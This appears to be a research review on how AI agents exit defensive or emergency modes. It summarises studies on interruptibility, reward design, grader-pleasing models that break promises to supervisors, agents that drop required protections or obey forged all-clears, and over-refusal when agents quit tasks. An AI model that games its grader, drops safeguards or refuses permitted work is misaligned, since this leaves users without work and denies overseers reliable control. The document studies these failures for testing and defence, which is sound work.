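*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this kind of change, from behaviour that is wrong but coherent to loops, contradictions and invented tool results, a "meltdown". It proposes detecting meltdowns by measuring how varied an agent's recent tool calls are, which a harness can do without interpreting the agent's text. However, Claude's last few hundred messages were mostly refusals, and this detector has little to measure once an agent stops calling tools. Counting the steps without a tool call would catch that case.

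### Gemini's "panic" in Pokémon

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a less extreme case. An independent developer had set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, a game in which the player's team of creatures can faint in battle. When the team was weak, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape immediately. Its play also got worse, and for long stretches it stopped using a tool for finding routes through the game's maps. Viewers of the live stream saw this often enough that they learned to recognise it.

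Google calls this "panic", in quotation marks. The term describes the model's output and doesn't show that the model felt anything. The account is also based on observation rather than an experiment. The model's team is usually weak in difficult parts of the game, and that difficulty could make the model play worse regardless of what it writes.

The team often really was weak during these episodes, so they aren't clear cases of a defensive mode outlasting its trigger. But the behaviour could have prolonged the danger, because the quickest way to safety is a good route to a place where the team can heal, and the model had stopped using the tool that finds routes. A defensive mode can sustain itself if it removes the means of leaving it. Similarly, SOHO's safe mode could not stabilise the spacecraft without its gyroscope.

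The same runs had a longer-lasting problem that Google calls "context poisoning". The harness replaced the detailed history with a summary every 100 turns and also stored a list of goals. If a false belief got into the summaries and goals, it could take a very long time to remove. The model spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later version of the game. Summarising a transcript therefore doesn't guarantee a fresh start. If the summary includes a warning that the project is compromised, the model keeps the warning but loses the details it would need to check it.

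Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it acts, and the repeated warnings appeared in that reasoning. This is a good reason to doubt that the Qwen3 result on running sums applies to alarms in general.

Developers have since replaced the models in both cases, so the cases show how an agent can get stuck but not how often current agents do. Jordan's much more recent results, from August 2026, suggest that earlier text in a conversation still strongly influences whether newer models refuse, although the results don't cover long tasks.

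### Crisis simulations

Some researchers have tested whether models de-escalate in simulated international crises. Like the restricted modes discussed here, a military escalation is a threat response that someone eventually has to end, although it usually involves doing more rather than less.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games, the models chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that were concessions. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

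Payne suggests two explanations. Training may make it easier for models to escalate than to concede, or the models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. Claude gave the second reason in one game, writing that backing down would show every rival that pressure works.

The rules of the game are at least as likely an explanation. Every game had a winner, so conceding moved a player closer to losing. The models were playing characters, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that refuses to concede under these conditions may just be playing well.

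Two other rules made it harder for players to de-escalate. The simulation let memories of most past actions fade but kept major betrayals prominent, like a latched alarm. It also sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident. The opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack and had no reliable way to tell that it wasn't. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games.

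The models could also hold back for a long time. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. But GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models when there was no deadline, so restraint was a losing strategy. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. The opponent remained a threat until the end of every game, so the results can't show whether a model would stand down once a danger had passed.

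A larger study from later in 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues), had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. They chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. "No escalation" was always an option, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 58% of its answers.

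The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. If an agent used a single model answer to decide whether to leave an emergency mode, the decision could depend partly on chance.

They also repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A fixed list of options can therefore hide a willingness to compromise, and this may have affected Payne's results too. But each question stands alone, so the study doesn't test whether a model that has already escalated can change course.

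Some evidence suggests that a small change to the instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, controlled eight countries. In one version, they instructed the model to write some private thoughts about how to de-escalate before each set of actions. This lowered the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero lowered it by 48%.

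Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times, on a model much weaker than those in the other two studies. The effect is still large for an instruction of fewer than 50 words, and it makes it less likely that models are inherently unable to de-escalate. But even with the new instruction, the games became more hostile over the 14 days. Thinking about de-escalation slowed the build-up but did not reverse it, which an agent must do to stand down.

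## How an agent could be trained to stand down

A developer could help an agent leave a defensive mode by writing better exit instructions, as Elbaum and Panter did for their wargame, or by training the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Exits are hard to train because the agent can't see whether the danger persists. It sees an alarm, the results of any checks, and perhaps a message that everything is fine. It must then choose whether to stay in the defensive mode, probe (run a check that would do little harm), ask someone with reset authority, or resume normal operation.

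### Setting the rewards

Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10, causing harm costs 100, and staying is worth 0. If the danger persists with probability p, and resuming would then cause harm instead of finishing the task, the expected value of resuming is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This is positive when p is below 10/110, so the agent should resume if the chance of danger is below 9.1%. Small errors in the reward move this threshold:

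| Reward during training | Resume when the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.1% |
| Staying earns a bonus of 1 for caution | 8.2% |
| The grader notices only half of the harm | 16.7% |
| The grader also counts the unnoticed half as finished tasks | 18.2% |
| Staying earns 1 per step, for ten steps or more | Never |

Errors in the reward can therefore make an agent leave the emergency or defensive mode too early or stay in it too long. The per-step bonus is the most extreme case, because the agent earns as much by waiting ten steps as by finishing a task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a real example of this kind, in which a program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

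The 9.1% threshold applies only if the agent has to choose between staying and resuming. Suppose that it can also ask a person, who always answers correctly, at a cost of 1 for the delay. Or it can run a probe for 0.5, which misses 10% of dangers and never gives a false alarm, and then resume if the probe finds nothing. The best choice is then:

| Chance of danger | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | Resume |
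| 0.6% to 5% | Probe |
| 5% to 90% | Ask |
| Above 90% | Stay |

If the grader doesn't penalize questions, asking never scores worse than resuming, and the agent may learn to ask every time. Users who already approve prompts out of habit would then get even more of them.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn to avoid situations where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time when the robot goes outside, it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay inside.

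An agent is safely interruptible if the effect of interruptions on its learning fades with time, so that it eventually acts as if nobody would interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

The first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. At each time step, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ × I, and its normal policy otherwise. The value of I depends on the situation and might be 1 at the edge of a cliff. θ starts below 1, because an agent that always had to stop in some situations might never learn what to do there, and rises towards 1 over time.

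Whether this is enough depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate how much future reward each action leads to. Q-learning calculates this as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if an interruption forced it. Suppose the best action in some situation is worth 10, and half the time an interruption forces an action worth 0. Q-learning values the situation at 10 and Sarsa at 5, so a Sarsa agent would choose an alternative worth 6 instead.

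Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, under standard assumptions such as a finite environment. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's normal policy.

The theory covers only part of what an agent needs to stand down. It assumes a correct reward and gives the agent no way to judge whether the danger has passed. It also leaves open how an agent should prepare for a scheduled interruption, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, to limit the damage to its work. The paper doesn't establish whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily gain the same property. Developers mostly train language models with such methods, so the proofs don't apply to those models.

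Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable either, because a correct alarm contains useful information. The Neural Simplex design instead penalised every proposed command that would have triggered a takeover. Ideally, an agent would change its behaviour after a correct alarm but not after a false one, and it needs examples of both to learn the difference.

### Matched pairs of alarms and all-clears

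Developers could provide these examples as matched pairs, two versions of a task that differ in one respect. This is a proposal, as no published study appears to train agents on pairs of alarms or all-clears. Suppose a coding agent finds a comment with instructions for AI tools to upload the project's passwords.

| Pair | Version where the agent should resume | Version where it should not |
|---|---|---|
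| Same alarm, danger absent or present | The comment is sample text for a security test, and nothing acts on it | The project's setup script really does send the passwords |
| Same all-clear, authorised or unauthorised | "The comment is harmless, carry on" arrives from the project's owner through the approval system | The same words appear in another file |

Both versions of the first pair contain the same suspicious words, so an agent that only reacts to those words, as some models in Li and Zhao's tests seem to have done, can't do well on both.

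The agent must be able to find out whether an alarm is real, for example by reading the setup script. If real and false alarms look the same whatever the agent does, it can learn only how often such alarms are real in the training data.

Half of the alarms in a set of matched pairs are real, which is far too many if danger is rare in use. With the detector and the rare danger from the earlier example, one quiet reading after the alarm leaves a 9.2% chance of danger in the training set but only 0.9% in use. If the threshold for resuming normal work is 9.1%, the agent will learn to stay in emergency mode after one quiet reading, when in use it should leave. Developers could correct for this by adding false alarms to the training set until the share of real alarms matches the share in use.

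The all-clear pair requires a form of authority that text can't imitate. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) tests agents in a simulation with legitimate and forged notices, and keeps the record of who may issue them outside the messages. Neither the words "human instruction" nor a label marking a message as the user's counts as permission. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests whose instructions models follow, allows for tools that have authority, such as an authenticated permission checker that the system's rules require the model to obey. A document doesn't gain that authority by claiming to contain an official decision.

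A training set should include genuine messages from colleagues who have no right to clear the alarm. *When the Plan Changes* can't show whether an agent would reject such messages, because it varied a notice's origin and whether it was authorized together.

The closest existing training data for this pair is probably *IH-Challenge* (2026), which trains models to recognize which instructions take priority. It includes requests that only look forbidden. In one type of example, the model is told never to reveal a secret PIN, and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing, which the model should provide.

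Training should include some cases that the agent can't settle alone. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused agents of mistakes in correct work and withheld the facts that would settle the matter. The agents should have kept the work and asked for evidence, but across 14 recent models, they damaged it in up to 60% of runs. The stronger models often damaged the work after finding evidence that supported it. Rewarding agents for believing every alarm would probably make this worse.

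### Training on tasks with and without a hazard

The study closest to matched-pair training is *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), in which Kang, Yin and colleagues trained an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They took ordinary tasks and added a hazard, such as a fake pop-up or a phishing page, but kept the goal the same and left a safe way to reach it.

The researchers kept an example with a hazard only if the agent recognised the hazard and finished the task without triggering it. A program checked for triggered hazards after every step, so an agent could not pass by triggering one and then tidying up. The final set had 2,199 ordinary examples, 460 with hazards, and 81 refusals for harmful requests or tasks with no safe solution. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, after the same number of training steps on different mixtures of data.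 The results in the two columns come from separate benchmarks.

| Training examples | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary and extra refusals in place of hazards | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Although there were only 81 refusal examples, they account for most of the attacks avoided. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals reduced the share of tasks completed from 49.7% to 43.2% and avoided almost no additional attacks. The extra refusals probably caused much of that drop, because removing the hazard examples without replacing them lowered the share by only about one percentage point.

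This is good evidence that more refusal training can make an agent less useful without making it safer. It is weaker evidence about standing down, because the hazard was present throughout each task. The agent had to work around it but never had to notice that a danger had ended. The count of attacks avoided also includes runs in which the agent failed by accident.

Kang and colleagues multiply the score for finishing a task by a safety score, which is zero if the agent triggers the hazard. This works well for choosing examples, but it would have a serious flaw as a reward for reinforcement learning on risky tasks. Causing harm and giving up would both earn zero, so the agent would lose nothing by risking harm instead of giving up. Their own reinforcement learning used only ordinary tasks, and it raised the share of tasks completed to 54.2% while lowering the share of attacks avoided by two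 percentage points.

Tests on paired tasks suggest that current models need practice both at acting and at holding back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differed by a single change that made it wrong to go ahead with one of them, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59% of the others. Success on one version barely predicted success on the other, so training an agent to finish tasks probably won't teach it when to hold back.

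Graders also need a rule for partial solutions. *AURA-Eval* (2026), another test with paired scenarios, counts a safe workaround as doing the task only if it is compatible with the outcome the user requested. By that standard, an agent that resumes the task but drops the part that triggered its caution has not fully stood down.

### Recovery without help

Training matters most where an agent would not recover by itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78.

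These were task errors, such as typing into the wrong field, so the figures can't be used to predict how long a defensive mode would last. They do suggest that a penalty for lingering should not start at the first step, because an immediate penalty would discourage short checks that often solve the problem.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no clear sign that it had noticed the error. A grader that rewards an agent for announcing that it is safe to continue would miss recoveries like these, and might teach agents to make the announcement whether or not it is true. Rewarding what the agent does next would be better.

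Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks may produce both more errors and more failures, which would explain some of the gap. Still, an agent that leaves its defensive mode but keeps one unnecessary restriction may achieve little more than one that stays in it.

### Sentry

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps agents recover from failures such as loops and unsupported reasoning. When Sentry detects a failure, it gives the agent up to five lessons from similar recoveries. The agent then continues its task while Sentry checks over the next ten steps whether the failure has stopped and useful progress has resumed. The result only determines whether Sentry stores a new lesson. The check is not an exit condition, because the agent doesn't have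 to pass it before continuing.

To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment of an intervention and continued each one with and without help. The share that recovered was 33.5% without help and 60.5% with it. The final score was better with help in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

Unneeded help could harm an agent's performance. On a shopping benchmark, the average score was 0.170 without Sentry and 0.468 with it. When the team removed the check on whether help was needed, the score fell to 0.136, lower than with no help. Keeping all the lessons in the agent's context permanently also reduced scores. In one run that used recovery rules from a different method, the agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. A permanent reminder to be careful after an alarm might similarly prolong a defensive mode.

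Developers could use a check like Sentry's to label good and bad exits for training, although Sentry itself doesn't retrain the model. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements about recovery in 81.8% of cases. That level of agreement makes the check useful for deciding which lessons to keep, but it is too low to use the check as a training reward if a premature exit could do serious harm.

### Agents that can quit but not resume

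Stopping, the opposite skill, is easier to add. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used instructions, without training, to give 12 models the option to quit in 144 simulated scenarios, which included banking, medical records and smart locks. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit in certain situations raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Under the stricter instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and its safety score more than doubled.

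An agent can quit most of its tasks and stay almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is plausible because the scenarios had vague instructions and a simulator designed to make failures likely, and helpfulness was already only about 1 out of 3. But with such scenarios, the study can't show how often the agents would quit ordinary, harmless tasks. One rule was to quit if the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences for any possible next action, which on a strict reading would stop almost any work.

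Quitting ended the task immediately, and the agent could not resume it. In many of these scenarios, the agent could have continued after a short answer from the user, such as which of two people should get access to a smart lock. It might be better for the agent to pause, save its work, and record what it needs to continue. Training could then reward the agent for pausing when it should and for resuming once it has the answer. This is also a proposal, and the study's results don't show how well models would resume.

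### Learning to please the grader

An agent that always exits correctly in training may still have learned the wrong rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that do what they believe the grader rewards, even when their developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell such a model from one that follows its developers' intent by watching what it does.

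Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change what each copy believed about its grader and the company's leaders. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by using a certain editing tool, and had them promise a supervisor not to use it.

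| Saved version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The versions came from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model with no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The widening gap is still a bad sign for using reinforcement learning to train agents to exit these modes, because more of the same kind of training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted.

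An agent that has learned which exits the grader approves of could get both halves of every matched pair right. Adding more pairs might not help, since training never penalises an agent that predicts the grader's judgments correctly. In real use, there may be no grader, or the agent may believe that its users care only about finished work. It could then leave its defensive mode too early. If it believes that a monitor rewards caution, it could stay in that mode too long.

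Developers could apply the same method to exits by training one copy of the agent to believe that the grader rewards quick exits and another to believe that it rewards caution. If the two copies exit at very different times in identical situations, the agent is probably acting on what it believes the grader rewards rather than on the evidence of danger.

Reward-seeking also changes what an agent learns from a flawed grader. In the incentive example, a grader that detects half of the harm raises the threshold for resuming from 9.1% to 16.7%, assuming the agent can't tell which harm will be detected. If it can, it may keep to the 9.1% threshold where harm would be detected and resume at almost any level of danger where it wouldn't, because undetected harm doesn't reduce its reward.

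## How to test whether an agent stands down correctly

In ordinary use, nobody may ever learn whether an agent was right to resume work after an alarm. Test designers decide when the danger starts and ends, so they can compare the agent's actions with the actual situation at each step.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to exit | Steps from the point at which the agent was entitled to leave until it resumes the task |
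| Premature-exit rate | Share of runs with a persisting danger in which the agent leaves anyway |
| Lingering rate | Share of runs in which the agent is still defensive a set number of steps after it was entitled to leave |
| Relapse rate | Share of exits after which the agent soon returns to the defensive mode |
| Task completion | Share of runs in which the agent finishes the task the user requested |
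| Safeguards in force | Share of exits after which every earlier protection still applies |

Testers should measure how long an agent lingers in an emergency or defensive mode from the moment it is allowed to leave, which may be later than the end of the danger. If only an engineer can clear the alarm and the engineer takes an hour, that hour shouldn't count against the agent.

An average time to exit can mislead because some runs never exit. Suppose eight of ten runs exit after 5 steps and two are still defensive when the test ends at step 200. The average is 5 steps without the stuck runs and 44 with them, and the second figure depends on when the test ends. It's better to report the share of runs that exit within 5 steps, 10 steps, 50 steps and so on.

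Testers should count an agent's actions, because it can announce that it is resuming its task and then do nothing. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts the commands an agent runs after a stop signal, and records separately whether the agent's final message mentions the signal. It also runs the same task with no stop signal, to confirm that the agent would otherwise have finished. A test of standing down needs a similar control with no alarm, so that testers can tell an agent that is still in emergency mode from one that can't do the task.

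Task completion is a very weak indicator of safety. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 328 office tasks, each with a planted risk. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, and 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task.

### A grid of twelve cases

The right behaviour depends on the state of the danger and on whether someone authorised to give an all-clear has done so. The proposed grid below combines these two factors. Published tests seem to cover only parts of it.

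| Danger | Genuine all-clear | No all-clear | Forged all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and still present | Stay, and show the evidence to whoever gave the all-clear | Stay and report | Stay and report the forgery |
| False alarm | Resume | Check; resume if the rules allow an exit on a passed check, otherwise ask | Stay and report the forgery |
| Resolved | Resume, with a probation period | Check; resume if the rules allow it, otherwise ask | Stay and report the forgery |
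| Recurring (gone for now, returns later) | Resume, then stop again when the danger returns | Check and resume if the rules allow it; stop when the danger returns, and ask a person after repeated relapses | Stay and report the forgery |

The correct response to a forged message is the same in all four rows because the forgery is itself a sign of an attack, whatever caused the original alarm. All four rows are still worth testing. If the original alarm was false, an agent that obeys the forgery may do no damage, so a test that looks only for damage would pass it even though it overrode a safeguard and avoided harm only by luck.

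The most debatable cell is the one where an authorised person gives the all-clear and is wrong. SOHO's controllers were in this position when they turned off the gyroscope that was correctly detecting a roll. An agent that always obeys will sometimes cause harm here, but one that overrules people whenever it disagrees is hard to control. As a compromise, the table has the agent stay in emergency or defensive mode only if it has specific evidence that the person may not have seen, and it presents that evidence. If the person has seen the evidence and still wants the agent to stand down, the decision should normally be theirs, at least where they would bear the harm.

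Stopping again is correct in the recurring row, so testers should exclude those returns from the relapse rate. The row also tests whether an agent ignores a new alarm because of an earlier all-clear.

### Raising and lowering the evidence

The grid treats danger as present or absent, but evidence often builds up and fades gradually. A hysteresis test raises the evidence of danger in steps, lowers it again, and compares the level at which the agent enters the defensive mode with the level at which it leaves.

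Suppose that a scanner reports how many of a project's five build scripts someone has altered. The testers raise the number from zero to five and bring it back to zero, and the agent gets a complete new report at each level. They also start some fresh runs at each level, with no history. The figures here are invented:

| Altered scripts | Defensive while rising | Defensive while falling | Defensive in fresh runs |
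|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 85% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 65% |
| 4 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the number of altered scripts rises, half of the runs are defensive at about 2.6. As it falls, the share doesn't drop to half until about 0.75. The fresh runs closely match the rising ones, so the difference comes from the agent's history, not the current report. The 20% of runs that are still defensive at zero altered scripts are lingering.

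Designers often want some gap, so testers should compare the measured gap with the intended one. They should also run the test at two speeds, because an agent that simply takes three steps to react will show a wide gap if the level changes at every step and almost none if each level lasts twenty steps.

Each report should replace the previous one, because if testers add a few reassuring messages after many alarming ones, a sensible agent may still think danger is more likely than it was at the start. The gap would then partly reflect good judgement.

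The area between the rising and falling curves uses all of the data, unlike the gap at the halfway point, and here it is about 1.6 scripts. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) calculates a similar area for an agent with a simulated mood. The area was zero without any memory of earlier moods, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. This order is unsurprising because the experiment built the inertia in, but it shows that the measure detects dependence on history. No one seems to have measured how large the gap is for alarms in current agents.

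### Tests of interrupted agents

An all-clear arrives in the middle of a task and changes what the agent should do. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) studied other messages of this kind, using 165 web tasks and six models. Each agent started with a request that was incomplete, wrong or too detailed. Once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in an uninterrupted run, the user added a detail, corrected an error or withdrew a requirement.

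A good way to measure time to exit is to follow Zou and colleagues, who report the share of runs that succeed within k actions of the message. When the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of runs within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models' success rates also leveled off after about 10 actions, so agents that adapted at all mostly did so quickly. If exits follow the same pattern, an agent that is still defensive 30 actions after an all-clear will probably stay that way, though nobody has checked this for alarms.

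They also compared each run with one that never received the message. With Opus, an added detail turned failure into success on 70 tasks and success into failure on one. But the agent in the comparison run lacked information it needed, so these counts mostly measure how much that information helped.

Testers need to inspect an agent's settings as well as its replies, because an agent might acknowledge an all-clear while keeping a restriction it had set earlier, such as a read-only flag on a folder. A similar failure occurred when an agent was comparing walking and driving times and the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change and still leave the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the old route.

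*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents resume when they shouldn't. In its June 2026 interruption scenarios, somebody stops a workflow, such as dispensing medication or moving goods in a warehouse, just before its next operation. A simulated user then presses the agent to carry on, perhaps because the job is nearly done. The agent may save its progress, report its status and ask for permission to resume. It fails if it resumes without clearance, or if it acknowledges the stop but keeps calling tools.

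Most of the 12 models tested did well. The average failure rate across all 12 was about 12%, according to one of the four models that judged the runs. Three of the tested models never failed, while Llama 3.3 70B failed 91% of the time.

These scenarios cover cases where the all-clear is missing, but not where it is forged, because the simulated user may not invent permission to resume. They also can't detect lingering, since an agent that stays paused forever passes. In a separate analysis, Jia and colleagues measure over-refusal by counting runs in which an agent stopped although a safe way to make progress was available. Models with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour differed substantially in how often they over-refused.

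The choice of judge can change the results a lot. For a related failure, slowness to accept a correction, the failure rate was among the lower ones when GPT-5.4, the main judge, labeled the runs, but Llama 4 Maverick marked about 85% of runs as unsafe. Across all categories, individual human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 on 78% of labels, about as often as they agreed with each other. A test of whether an agent stands down can avoid much of this problem by having software record whether the danger was present and what the agent did.

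### Two runs from the same state

A success after a recovery step doesn't prove that the step helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this by copying a run at the point of decision and continuing it twice, once with the recovery step and once without. The step counts as a rescue if only the run with it succeeds, and as a harm if only the run without it succeeds.

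Their agent, based on the model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a text-based simulation. In some runs, they replaced one observation with an outdated one. The recovery step was to look at the surroundings again. These are the results on 106 tasks when the agent looked again immediately:

| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 percentage points |
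| Out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 percentage points |

Neither change is clearly different from zero with this many tasks. The counts are more informative than an average because they show that the step changed the outcome of 27 of the 106 runs with outdated observations, and that more than a third of those changes were for the worse.

The method is easy to apply to exits. Testers could copy a run just before the all-clear and send the all-clear to only one of the copies. They could also copy a run before a false alarm and raise the alarm in only one. The second test measures how much a false alarm damages a task, including damage that lasts after the agent resumes.

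Xiao and colleagues removed randomness from the model's output, so the two copies differed only in the recovery step. Most agents in use have some randomness. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time by chance, two identical copies will have different outcomes in 42% of pairs, and half of those would look like rescues by the recovery step even if the step had no effect. Testers of these agents therefore need many copies of each run, with and without the step.

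The other precaution is to include a dummy step as a control. In a further experiment, ten tasks that would otherwise have failed succeeded when the agent looked again, but eight of them also succeeded when it looked again without seeing the result. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the pause or the extra text. An all-clear could likewise change the agent's behavior regardless of what it says, so one group of runs should receive a neutral message at the same point instead.

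Xiao and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict when looking again would help. Over 300 runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never intervened in the 75 runs with correct observations. It wasn't clearly better than a plain error detector that intervened about as often, which turned 6 failures into successes and caused no new failures.

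### Safeguards that disappear during recovery

An agent can resume at the right time and finish its task but still drop a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this happens. Seven models worked on file edits, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as making a backup before changing a file. In some runs, the service that performed this step failed, and the agent had to decide how to continue.

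Agents dropped a required protection in 41 of 249 runs after a fault that targeted the protective service, and in 9 of 247 runs after a random fault. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still finished the task, so a user who saw only the result would have had no reason to worry.

The gap between 41 and 9 partly reflects how often the agents ran into a fault, which differed between the two conditions. A bigger problem is that agents also skipped protections when nothing had gone wrong, in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it worked without one from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Testers should therefore record which protections were in force before the alarm as well as after the exit, so that they don't mistake an agent that never had any for one that kept them.

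In a second experiment with four models, agents went ahead in 68 runs even after receiving a genuine warning that the protection was missing.

Enforcing the protection outside the agent worked. In Ma and colleagues' system, the harness keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action, and the agent can't edit it. For an upload, the conditions might be a clean scan and permission to send the file. The agent can use a different scanner if the usual one is down, but the scan counts only for the exact contents it covered, so changing the file afterwards invalidates the scan. The harness checks the conditions immediately before the action, whichever tool the agent uses, and blocks the action if any condition isn't met.

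Ma and colleagues compared runs without enforcement, with blocking alone, and with blocking plus guided recovery, in which the harness also tells the agent which condition is missing and how it could meet it. All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Guided recovery affected how much work the agents finished safely after a fault:

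| Model | Blocking alone | Blocking and guided recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (78%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

The gain varied between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus improved less than the two models in the table. The two models that gained most would otherwise have left a lot of legitimate work undone, a form of lingering caused by the safeguard itself.

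Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly built gate should produce zero losses, so their zero-loss result mainly confirms that the gate worked on the actions it covered. The gate offers no protection if an agent finds a tool that bypasses it.

They also ran scripted tests, without a language model, of permissions that were forged, reused or out of date. The basic system rejected the forged and reused ones but accepted all 112 actions whose permission had become invalid since the start of the session, for example because somebody had revoked it. A version that checked the current permission before each action rejected all 112. An agent should also check before each action that an all-clear still holds, since it may have become wrong after it was given.

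Restarting a paused agent can also cause losses. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) examines how software frameworks for agents save a paused run and continue it later. Three major frameworks document incompatible rules for resuming a run, and two of them break their own stated or implied rules. A resumed run could repeat a completed payment or mishandle a human's approval. Testers should therefore check the harness as well as the model, by pausing a run that has a pending approval and a completed payment and checking that both are unchanged when it resumes.

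### How many trials a test needs

A clean record in a small test is weak evidence that an error is rare. If an agent's true premature-exit rate in dangerous cases is p, the chance of no premature exits in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% rate therefore has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a premature exit.

| Trials with no premature exit | True rate could still be about |
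|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(These are upper limits at 95% confidence. For larger tests, the limit is close to 3/n.)

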